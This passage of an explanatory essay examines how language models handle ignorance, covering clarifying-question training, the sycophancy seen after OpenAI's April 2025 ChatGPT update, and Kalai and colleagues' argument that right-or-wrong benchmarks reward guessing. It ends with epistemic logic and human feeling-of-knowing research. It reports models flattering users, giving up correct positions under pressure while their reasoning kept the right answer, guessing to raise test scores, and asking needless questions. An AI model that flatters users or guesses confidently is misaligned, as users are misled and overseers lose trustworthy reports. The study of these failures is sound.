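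| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Rating by final answers was better for all three models, but this rater saw the later turns and knew what each user wanted, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of looking ahead. All the models in the table asked a question every time, so the scores show which questions were useful, not whether the models knew when to ask.

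The researchers trained another version that could either ask a clarifying question or answer, and broke ties in favour of answering. The Llama 2 version chose to ask in about 56% of cases. Its choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous only slightly more often than random choices in the same proportions, 53.7% of the time against 52.1%. It was better at recognising when a direct answer would be right, with 61.9% accuracy against 55.4% at random.

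Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the idea to longer conversations. Their value for a reply m is

E[R*(conversation so far, m, simulated continuation)]

where E is the average over several continuations and R* scores the whole conversation. The score rewards success at the task and an engaging exchange, and subtracts for length. Another language model plays the user and has a hidden goal, such as a finished article or a working program.

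In one example, the user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A supplies code that also changes everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user did not request. Reply B asks about such choices first. A judge of helpfulness, looking only at the replies, preferred A. A test of immediate task success gave both replies zero, because A's code was wrong and B had not yet written any. When the researchers simulated the next few turns, B scored much higher.

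The training carried over to a different set of questions, some of them ambiguous. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, asked for clarification on 16.26% of the ambiguous questions, and the trained one on 52.84%. Direct answers to the clear questions fell from 90.40% to 72.32%, so the trained model asked needlessly about more than a quarter of them. A greater tendency to ask explains only some of the improvement, because the gap between how often the model asked about ambiguous and clear questions also grew, from about 7 percentage points to 25.

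Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with one of the assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. One participant complained of having to repeat information, which suggests that the model sometimes asked questions without checking whether the user had already answered them.

Simulated conversations help because the simulated user has information the model lacks and will supply it when asked. They help much less with knowledge gaps, because a user who asks for the botanist's birthday usually doesn't know it and may thank the model as warmly for a wrong date as for the right one.

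### Flattery and the weaknesses that fade

Developers might ask users themselves for ratings, since users know what they meant. OpenAI did so for an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In an account quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The ratings recorded whether users liked a reply, which is a poor measure of whether it later proved correct.

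Models have changed a great deal since then. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, November 2026), a Stanford study, retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It fitted a trend to each effect and counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. By that measure, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

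The finding that models often invent references no longer holds. In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist, but recent models given the same prompts rarely invent any. Models have also largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenges them. They still hallucinate in specialised subjects, though less than before. Three findings grew stronger, including the finding that models match their praise to the user's preference.

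This pattern partly fits the argument about ratings. A developer can check whether a reference exists or whether a model has abandoned a correct answer, and can train against these faults. There is no similar standard for checking praise of an essay, and a reward based on what people like may reinforce such praise. But Queen and Zou measured how models behave, not how developers trained them, so their results do not establish the cause of the pattern. Another of their findings fits the argument less well. Models acting as judges now favour longer answers less than they did, although that too is a matter of preference.

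Some of the caving that Queen and Zou count as expired returns in longer conversations. Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, had a language model play a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns. All seven models tested gave way more often as the conversation went on. Where a model's written reasoning was available, it often still contained the correct position when the reply conceded the point. In those cases, the reply did not show that the model had the right answer.

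Models can also be vague when they have a definite judgment to give. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Rajtmajer, 2026) compared how seven models judged the same conduct or opinion when it was attributed to a third party and when the user presented it as their own. The models softened or withheld criticism in the second case, most of all when the user seemed lonely or distressed, and often gave non-committal replies. A rater who sees only "It depends on the circumstances" cannot tell whether the model lacks the facts or is avoiding criticism of the user.

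## Test scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know"

Developers also judge their models with tests that use an answer key, rather than a rater's taste, to decide whether a reply is true. Most of these tests mark "I don't know" as wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining gives models a tendency to make things up, and that this scoring then helps the tendency persist.

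They begin with a question they put to three chatbots in November 2025: "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT said that one of the most common meanings was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude described an investment fund traded in New York, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. The paper's illustration gives "Production Guild of Great Britain" as one expansion. None admitted that it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the letters, although either reply would have been reasonable.

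Asking a model to answer only if it knows may not stop it from guessing. In an earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and added "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

### From judging statements to producing them

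The first half of the argument is about pretraining and assumes that every statement in the training text is true. To show that a model will still produce falsehoods, Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks, writing a valid statement and classifying a given statement as valid or false. Any language model can be used as a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff. They prove that a model that classifies badly in this way must also write falsehoods.

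Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, and let |V| and |E| be their sizes. Half the items in the classification test come from the training distribution and half are random picks from E. The cutoff is 1/|E|. If err is the chance that a statement the model writes is false, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong, then

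err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the total the training distribution gives them.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. A false statement above the cutoff adds 1/(2|E|) to the classifier's error. The model writes that statement with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err. A true statement below the cutoff adds half its training probability to the classifier's error. The model gives all such true statements together a probability of at most |V|/|E|. If it puts about the right total probability below the cutoff, the rest of that total must be on false statements.

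For example, if the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The cutoff is 1/364, so the classifier calls every date false. Its only mistake is to reject the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is ½. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

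A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it wouldn't violate the bound, because its δ would be close to 1 unless the training text were nearly all "I don't know". Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the model gives the statements above the cutoff too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability down or up reduces the training loss. A pretrained model is therefore calibrated in the limited sense that its probabilities match frequencies in the text.

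Later training can break this match, so the bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of answers combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to every question the two could not answer.

Some errors come from a poor method rather than missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model processes text as tokens, here D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Such reasoning would not recover a birthday missing from the training text.

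### Facts that appear only once

For facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, the bound takes a more concrete form. Count the questions that the training data answers exactly once, and divide by N, the number of training examples. This is the singleton rate, sr. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, and conclude that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The correction terms lower that figure somewhat. With 100 million examples and δ at zero, they take off about 2 percentage points and leave 18%. With one million they take off about 12 and leave 8%.

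The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist's notebook contains many species seen only once, there are probably many more that the naturalist hasn't seen. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday statements in a sample are about people mentioned only once, about a fifth of further statements will be about people who are not in the sample. The unavoidable errors are about those missing people. An ideal learner would memorise a date it had seen once, though a real model may fail to.

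Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contained the first version of this result, but it did not include questions or "I don't know" answers. The 2026 version adds both, and also gives a matching upper bound by showing that an efficient, calibrated learner can have an error rate barely above the singleton rate. The singleton rate is therefore close to the error rate of an ideal calibrated learner. Kalai and colleagues add that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support this relationship.

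Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and the theory sets no minimum error rate for them because every capital appears many times in the training text. The theory has more trouble with references to books and articles. Authors and publishers repeat these in many places, so few should appear only once in the training text, yet models were notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles. If so, no statistical limit prevented developers from fixing the fault, which fits Queen and Zou's finding that recent models rarely invent references.

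### Why admissions in the training text are not enough

Pretraining text that contains many admissions of ignorance may still not teach a model to admit its own. The theorem allows for any number of such admissions. The proofs that accompany *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* construct a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen. For a question with no answer in the data, it says "I don't know" as often as the text would, and otherwise picks an answer at random.

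Suppose writers who mention the birthdays of minor botanists say the date is unknown 30% of the time. Asked about a botanist it has never read about, a learner that matches the frequencies in this text admits ignorance 30% of the time and invents a date the other 70%. It also says "unknown" 30% of the time about a botanist whose date it has stored. The admissions in the text reflect what the writers knew, so the learner can't use them to identify gaps in its own knowledge. To decline every question it couldn't answer, it would have to depart from the frequencies in the text, and pretraining penalises that.

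Answering "I don't know" more often would lower the error rate, because the learner would attempt fewer questions. The rate would fall for both known and unknown botanists, as it did with randomly placed "I don't know" targets in the experiments by Kang and colleagues.

### What a right-or-wrong mark rewards

Later stages of training could correct the habit of guessing, and Kalai and colleagues accept that several techniques reduce it. They object to how developers then compare the resulting models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Some answer must be right, so p is always above zero, and guessing scores better on average however unsure the model is.

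OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a model guessing "September 10" for a birthday it doesn't know, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guessed would score about 3 points and make about 997 false statements. A model that declined every question would score zero and rank below it.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its marking guide, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with faults such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer can score higher than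 an honest "I don't know".

Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine, also reports how far models' stated confidence is from their accuracy. That figure doesn't measure hallucination either, because a model that answered every question wrongly but stated 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The results show how much a right-or-wrong score can leave out.

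| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

The headline figure is usually the first column, where o4-mini scores best. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, and few people applying that ranking would prefer o4-mini.

The researchers then told both models that only right answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer. Its right answers rose to 21.8%, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. About 43% of the answers it gave before the change were right, compared with roughly 9% of the extra ones. It had mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong, so the smaller number of right answers in the table reflects some knowledge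 of its own limits.

The case is also slight evidence against the argument, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy on this test was lower. Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores influence every choice a developer makes about data, architecture and algorithms. That is plausible, but they infer it from incentives and don't measure how often a developer has rejected a more honest model because of its score.

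### Charging for mistakes, and saying so

A penalty of L for each wrong answer leads to the confidence threshold given in *Honesty over Accuracy*. If a right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so a model should answer only if p is above

t = L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 sets this threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. A penalty of 0 gives the ordinary right-or-wrong score, with a threshold of 0. A test can create the same incentive by giving no credit for wrong answers and partial credit equal to the threshold for "I don't know". If "I don't know" earns 75% of a mark, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

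Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests of language models also state the penalty in each question. They want the best-known benchmarks to adopt this, since developers give little attention to separate tests of hallucination. The right penalty depends on the use, because a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Stating the penalty lets one model do best under all of the scoring rules by adjusting how cautious it is. Otherwise it can only guess how cautious to be, and a cautious model will do best under some rules and a bold one under others.

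To test this, they ran SimpleQA in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, scoring each model with and without a simple consistency check. In the check, the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and said "I don't know" if they didn't. Each cell in the table shows the average score per question without the check, then with it.

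| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the error rate can be calculated from the first two columns. The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to about 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a drop from 0.49 to 0.42 and might discard the check. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raises the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

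The penalty accounts for most of that reversal, since models also score higher with the check in the middle column, where the prompt didn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty helped the models without the check, and GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 because it declined to answer more often. When Kalai and colleagues stated that there was no penalty, the check no longer lowered accuracy for any model, but they had changed the check for that condition so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.

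About 14% of GPT-5's answers passed the check but were wrong, which means the model gave two matching wrong answers. This kind of check can't catch errors like those in the missing-passage experiment, where a model gave the same wrong answer nearly every time.

### Knowing the price of a mistake

When the question stated one of the higher penalties, 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. Each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

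If a model answers a share a of the questions and gets a share q of those answers right, its score is

a × [q − L(1 − q)]

The score is negative exactly when q is below L/(1 + L). So at the penalty of 9, each model got fewer than 90% of the questions it chose to answer right, although it had been told to answer only when more than 90% confident. With one exception, the models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

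The instruction states the penalty L, but the model still has to estimate p, the probability that its answer is correct. Stating the penalty gives the model a reason to use its knowledge of what it knows, but doesn't improve that knowledge. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models overestimated p or estimated it fairly and failed to act on it.

GPT-5's results suggest that it did not use some of the information available to it. It scored 0.18 when it was told about the penalty of 1 but worked alone, and 0.28 when it had the check but was not told about the penalty. Disagreement between its own answers was a sign of uncertainty that it could have used, although the check also benefited from a second attempt and a separate comparison.

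A model may not need more general ability to say "I don't know." OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, but a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

### What a three-way score leaves out

People who use chatbots rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Someone who asks how many people a lift can carry doesn't add that a mistake would lose the model nine points, but still expects it to treat the question as serious. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and note that a test with hidden penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model judges the stakes correctly. But someone has to set those penalties, and the right ones vary with the user and the application. A model that does well with stated penalties has shown it can adjust its caution, but it might still be too cautious or not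 cautious enough when nobody states the stakes.

Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out many answers a careful person would give. "Sometime in autumn" is a true and useful answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but it doesn't fit well into any of the three categories. Neither does "I would guess September", or a biography that leaves out a doubtful date. Kalai and colleagues chose the three categories for simplicity and say that better tests would account for degrees of doubt. Attaching a numerical confidence to everything would also be a nuisance, and they give the example of a model announcing that it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

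The formal theory leaves out most cases where the model lacks context. In the preprint's example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Nothing in the prompt or the reply reveals the mistake, so it isn't an error under the theory's definition. The theory partly covers "Did Maria approve the budget yesterday?", because a false "yes" is still a false statement. But under the theory, asking for the minutes can't be worth more than answering "I don't know".

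Web search would fill many knowledge gaps, but it would not fix the scoring problem. When a search finds nothing, a model still scores higher on average on a right-or-wrong test by guessing than by saying "I don't know".

### How often current models guess

At least one prominent public test now penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, started with 6,000 questions on subjects ranging from law to software. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

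The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It estimates how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. In October 2026, version 1.1 of the test removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

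Leading models differ widely on this measure. On the December 2026 board of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both had a rate of 4%. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before answering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall result, at maximum effort, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which is roughly 57% of the questions it did not get right.

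At high effort, Fable 5.2 got 77% right and had a net score of 64, which again implies that it gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on about 57% of the questions it didn't get right. The extra reasoning produced more right answers but seems to have done little to change how readily the model guessed on the rest.

A low rate is easy to get by knowing little and declining a lot. After the two Gemini models, the lowest rate on the board was 8%, for a very small model called LFM3-1.7B. The rate also says nothing about how many questions a model can answer, and which model is preferable depends on the cost of a mistake. Compare Fable 5.2 with an invented, more cautious model that gets 40 questions in 100 right and 2 wrong and declines the other 58:

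| | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79 | 12 | 67 | −29 |
| Invented cautious model | 40 | 2 | 38 | 22 |

The last column assumes that Fable 5.2 would behave the same under both rules. If a question stated the higher penalty, Fable 5.2 might decline to answer more often, as the models in the SimpleQA experiment did.

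### Questions from ordinary life

Unlike benchmark questions, many questions that people ask don't have one short answer. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published the first results of a project in which its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They marked the replies by hand, partly on whether the replies expressed uncertainty and acknowledged that their information might be out of date.

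Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many chatbot answers were reliable, and that no chatbot repeated the central false claims circulating about the more sensitive subjects. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. This kind of knowledge gap is especially hard to notice, because a model stores an outdated figure in the same way as a valid one and retrieves it just as easily.

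Some rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but several chatbots gave a single answer as if it applied everywhere, even though the user hadn't said where they lived. They should have asked, or set out the rule for each nation. An answer key with only the English rule would have marked the single answer as right. Twenty-two questions are too few to show how common these faults are, but asking them repeatedly exposed answers that changed from day to day, which a test that asks each question once would miss.

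The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, found a similar pattern when it compared chatbots' answers about public services with official sources. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, many answers were correct, but the chatbots rarely admitted that they didn't know something and attempted every query, even when the result was incomplete or wrong. The models included Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest hallucination rate of any model when Artificial Analysis launched its test. The institute's finding describes the chatbots as a group, so Haiku may have been better than the others. Declining a short factual question may also be easier than declining part of a long answer. A reply about a benefit claim needs several facts, and a model that has most of them can write a fluent paragraph even though it lacks one.

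## What knowing one's own ignorance requires in logic and in human memory

Penalising wrong answers gives a model an incentive to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but the model still has to recognise when it doesn't know. People face the same problem. Logicians have worked out how much an agent that makes mistakes can know about its own ignorance, and psychologists have measured how people decide that they don't know something.

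### Two kinds of introspection

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, took shape in Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Its notation uses Kp for "the agent knows p", Bp for "the agent believes p", ¬ for "not" and → for "implies". On the usual reading, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, Kp is true when p holds in every possible world consistent with the agent's information. Nobody can know a falsehood, so Kp → p, but a belief can be false.

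Two principles describe what an agent knows about its own knowledge:

- Positive introspection: Kp → KKp. If the agent knows p, it knows that it knows p.
- Negative introspection: ¬Kp → K¬Kp. If the agent doesn't know p, it knows that it doesn't.

An agent may decline a question it could have answered if its positive introspection fails. A failure of negative introspection may lead it to answer without realising that it doesn't know.

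Hintikka accepted positive introspection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* gives an argument for it that applies to a strict notion of knowledge, on which knowing p takes evidence so conclusive that no further inquiry could give a reason to stop believing p. If the evidence left open the possibility that one does not know p, further inquiry might reveal that one does not, which would be a reason to stop believing p. So conclusive evidence for p must also show that one knows p. Philosophers still dispute the principle for looser notions of knowledge.

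They agree much more widely in rejecting negative introspection, which is more demanding than positive introspection. *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model* (2021) points out that negative introspection together with Kp → p yields positive introspection. The reverse does not hold. In the logic of *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025), for example, agents have positive introspection but not negative. One easy objection to negative introspection is that people who have never heard of a botanist don't know when she was born, but they have never thought about their ignorance either. A more serious objection concerns people who have thought about the question and got it wrong.

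### Why a mistaken agent cannot always know that it doesn't know

Suppose a historian is sure that the botanist was born in 1828, when the right year is 1831. Let p be "the botanist was born in 1828", and make four assumptions about the historian:

- Beliefs are consistent: Bp → ¬B¬p.
- Knowledge implies belief: Kp → Bp.
- Believing something implies believing that one knows it: Bp → BKp.
- Negative introspection holds: ¬Kp → K¬Kp.

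A contradiction follows in five steps.

1. The historian believes p, but p is false, so the historian doesn't know p: ¬Kp.
2. By negative introspection, the historian knows this: K¬Kp.
3. Knowledge implies belief, so the historian believes it too: B¬Kp.
4. The historian also believes p, and therefore believes that he knows p: BKp.
5. He now believes both that he knows p and that he doesn't, which breaks the assumption that his beliefs are consistent.

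An agent that meets all four conditions therefore has no false beliefs. The argument also rules out true beliefs that aren't knowledge, because it uses the falsehood of p only in step 1, to show that the historian doesn't know p. If he had come to believe the right year, 1831, by misreading an entry about somebody else, he wouldn't know that either, and the same contradiction would follow. So under these assumptions Bp → Kp, which means that every belief is knowledge.

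Wolfgang Lenzen studied this strong kind of belief in the 1970s, and Robert Stalnaker uses the argument against negative introspection in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*. Allowing for mistakes requires giving up at least one of the four assumptions.

Giving up consistency doesn't help much, because the historian would be sure of the date and also sure that he didn't know it, and the logic wouldn't determine which to say. Knowledge may not always imply belief. A nervous pupil who gives the right date might know it even though he thinks he is guessing. But if the historian knew of his ignorance only in that way, he wouldn't believe that he was ignorant and so wouldn't act on it.

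The third assumption depends on what counts as belief. According to *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017), Stalnaker uses "belief" to mean subjective certainty, and somebody who is certain of a date takes himself to know it. In the everyday sense, the historian can believe that the year was 1828 and admit that he doesn't know. Negative introspection can then hold without contradiction. An agent can therefore be wrong and still always know when it doesn't know, as long as it is never certain of anything it doesn't know.

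Halpern (2013) makes a related point with probabilities in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, where an agent is certain of a fact if it gives that fact a probability of 1. With one fixed set of probabilities, an agent can be certain of a falsehood only in worlds that it gives a probability of zero. If it gives every world a positive probability, it can't be certain of anything false, and both kinds of introspection hold for certainty, but it can be certain of very little. For example, a historian who gives 1831 even one chance in a hundred isn't certain of 1828, and he can be certain that he isn't.

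Stalnaker keeps the first three assumptions, drops negative introspection, and adds that an agent knows what it does and doesn't believe. Someone with no belief about the botanist's birth year therefore knows that they have none and, since knowledge requires belief, can conclude that they don't know the year. In this logic, an agent knows that it doesn't know p exactly when it doesn't believe p. It can always recognise ignorance that comes from having no belief, but not ignorance that comes from a confident mistake or a belief that is true by luck.

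### The feeling of knowing

People can't always tell what they have in memory. Someone who draws a blank on a name may recall it the next morning, or pick it out of a list at once. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether people can tell such temporary failures from real gaps. Participants tried to recall the answer to a question. If they failed, they judged whether they knew it well enough to recognise it, and then took a recognition test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, the feeling of knowing was a fairly accurate guide to which answers people would recognise.

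Hart suggested that people have a memory monitor, which detects whether an item is stored before they retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk without opening them. Such a monitor would save people from searching for items that aren't stored. It would also still work when retrieval failed or produced the wrong answer.

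Koriat doubted that people have one, and objected to how researchers had looked for it. Suppose participants were asked to name the tiny principality between France and Spain. The experimenter usually moved on if a participant said "Andorra", but asked for a feeling-of-knowing judgment if the participant said "Liechtenstein", as if nothing had come to mind. But that participant does have an answer in mind, and the request reveals that it is wrong. According to Koriat, earlier studies had consistently found a stronger feeling of knowing after wrong answers than when nothing came to mind. Stalnaker's logic predicts this division, since what matters to the person is whether something came to mind, not whether it was right.

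### Partial recall raises confidence whether or not it is correct

Koriat's explanation is that people try to retrieve the answer and judge whether they know it by how much comes to mind and how easily. They can't directly check whether what comes to mind is correct. To test this, Koriat needed a task in which the right and wrong parts of a memory could be counted separately.

In the first experiment, 30 students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second per string. They spent the next 18 seconds mostly naming the ink colours of words, to keep them from rehearsing the string, and then reported as many letters as they could. Each correct letter earned a point, but any wrong letter lost all the points for that string, which gave them a reason to leave out letters they doubted. For every string, they then rated their chance of recognising it on a scale from 0 to 100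 and tried to pick it out of eight strings.

| Letters reported | Average rating | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

Both columns rise with the number of letters, although people with only one letter greatly underrated their chances. Koriat then separated correct letters from wrong ones. For the same number of correct letters, more wrong letters went with higher ratings in 19 of 20 comparisons and with poorer recognition in 15 of 19. Twice, a participant reported four wrong letters that were the previous string. The ratings for those two reports averaged 90, as high as for a complete and correct report.

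The ratings were still useful because 88.8% of the letters people reported were correct. What people recall is usually mostly correct, so the amount they recall is a good guide to whether the rest is in memory. People also had some sense of their accuracy. When they reported four letters, their average rating was 88.6 if all were right and 82.0 if some were wrong.

A second experiment, with 24 students and five-letter strings, suggests where that sense comes from. Participants began their reports sooner when the letters were right. With the number of letters held constant, they gave higher ratings after quick reports than after slow ones (43.1 against 38.8), so they may have used speed as a clue to accuracy. Wrong letters again raised the ratings, but this time had no clear effect on recognition.

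These results show that the feeling of knowing can be fairly accurate without a memory monitor, though they don't rule one out. A monitor that responded only to the stored string should not give a stronger signal when people recalled more wrong letters. Koriat accepts that the task was artificial and most of the evidence correlational. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* reports a similar pattern with general-knowledge questions. People felt more strongly that they knew the answer when a question tended to bring answers to mind, whether or not they later recognised the right one.

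Questions that tend to bring the wrong answer to mind should therefore mislead people about what they know. Koriat had found this in a 1976 study where people matched pairs of opposites in English with their translations in unrelated languages. Stronger feelings of knowing went with correct matches on items that most people got right, but with incorrect matches on items that most people got wrong. These feelings therefore helped people recognise their own ignorance only on the first set of items.

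### Quick and slow ways of saying "I don't know"

People often admit ignorance too quickly to have searched their memory thoroughly. Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey proposed in 1981 that people decide whether they know something in two stages. They first look for anything relevant to the question, and if they find nothing, they say "I don't know" at once. If they find something, they have to work out whether it answers the question, so they take longer to say they don't know.

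This leads to the odd prediction that people should take longer to say "I don't know" after reading that the answer is unknown than after reading nothing about it. The statement that the answer is unknown is itself relevant information, and checking it takes time. *Knowing That You Don't Know* (Klin, Guzmán and Levine, 1997) extended this work to stories in six experiments. Participants took longer to say "don't know" when the story had stated that the fact was unknown than when it had not mentioned it.

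The quick response saves effort, because people otherwise tend to spend the most time on the questions they are least likely to get right. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) describes giving up early on very hard items as a partial remedy. But a person can remember relevant material without knowing the answer. Somebody who has read three articles about the botanist has plenty to look through, even if none gives her birthday.

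Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose a similar sequence for the feeling of knowing. The familiarity of the question's words affects the feeling early. The amount that comes to mind affects it later, and only if the question seemed familiar enough to be worth a search. A person can therefore give up too soon on a fact they know because the question used unfamiliar words.

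### Reasoning from what one would remember

People also judge what they don't know by reasoning about their own memory. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure that he hadn't, because "It's not something that one would forget." He inferred this from having no memory of a handshake, not from a memory of never meeting Nixon.

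A simple calculation shows when this is reasonable. Let p be the chance, before searching one's memory, that an event happened, and h the chance that one would remember it if it had. If people never remember events that didn't happen, the chance that it happened, given that one has no memory of it, is

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p, the prior probability of the event, is 50%. If a person would remember the event 95% of the time, having no memory of it lowers the probability to about 5%, and "no" is a fair answer. If they would remember it only 20% of the time, the probability is still about 44%, and the honest answer is "I don't know". Two people who search their memories and find nothing should therefore answer differently if one was much more likely to remember the event.

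Gentner and Collins tested whether people reason like this by asking 14 students about imaginary people. In one scenario, a niece had seen an oriole and a starling, and the students rated the chance that she had seen a robin, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In another version, she didn't remember seeing a robin. The students also rated the chance that she had seen something less memorable, in this case a wren. The average ratings across ten such scenarios were as follows.

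| | Memorable item | Less memorable item |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing said about memory | 2.39 | 0.12 |
| The person doesn't remember it | −0.97 | −0.59 |

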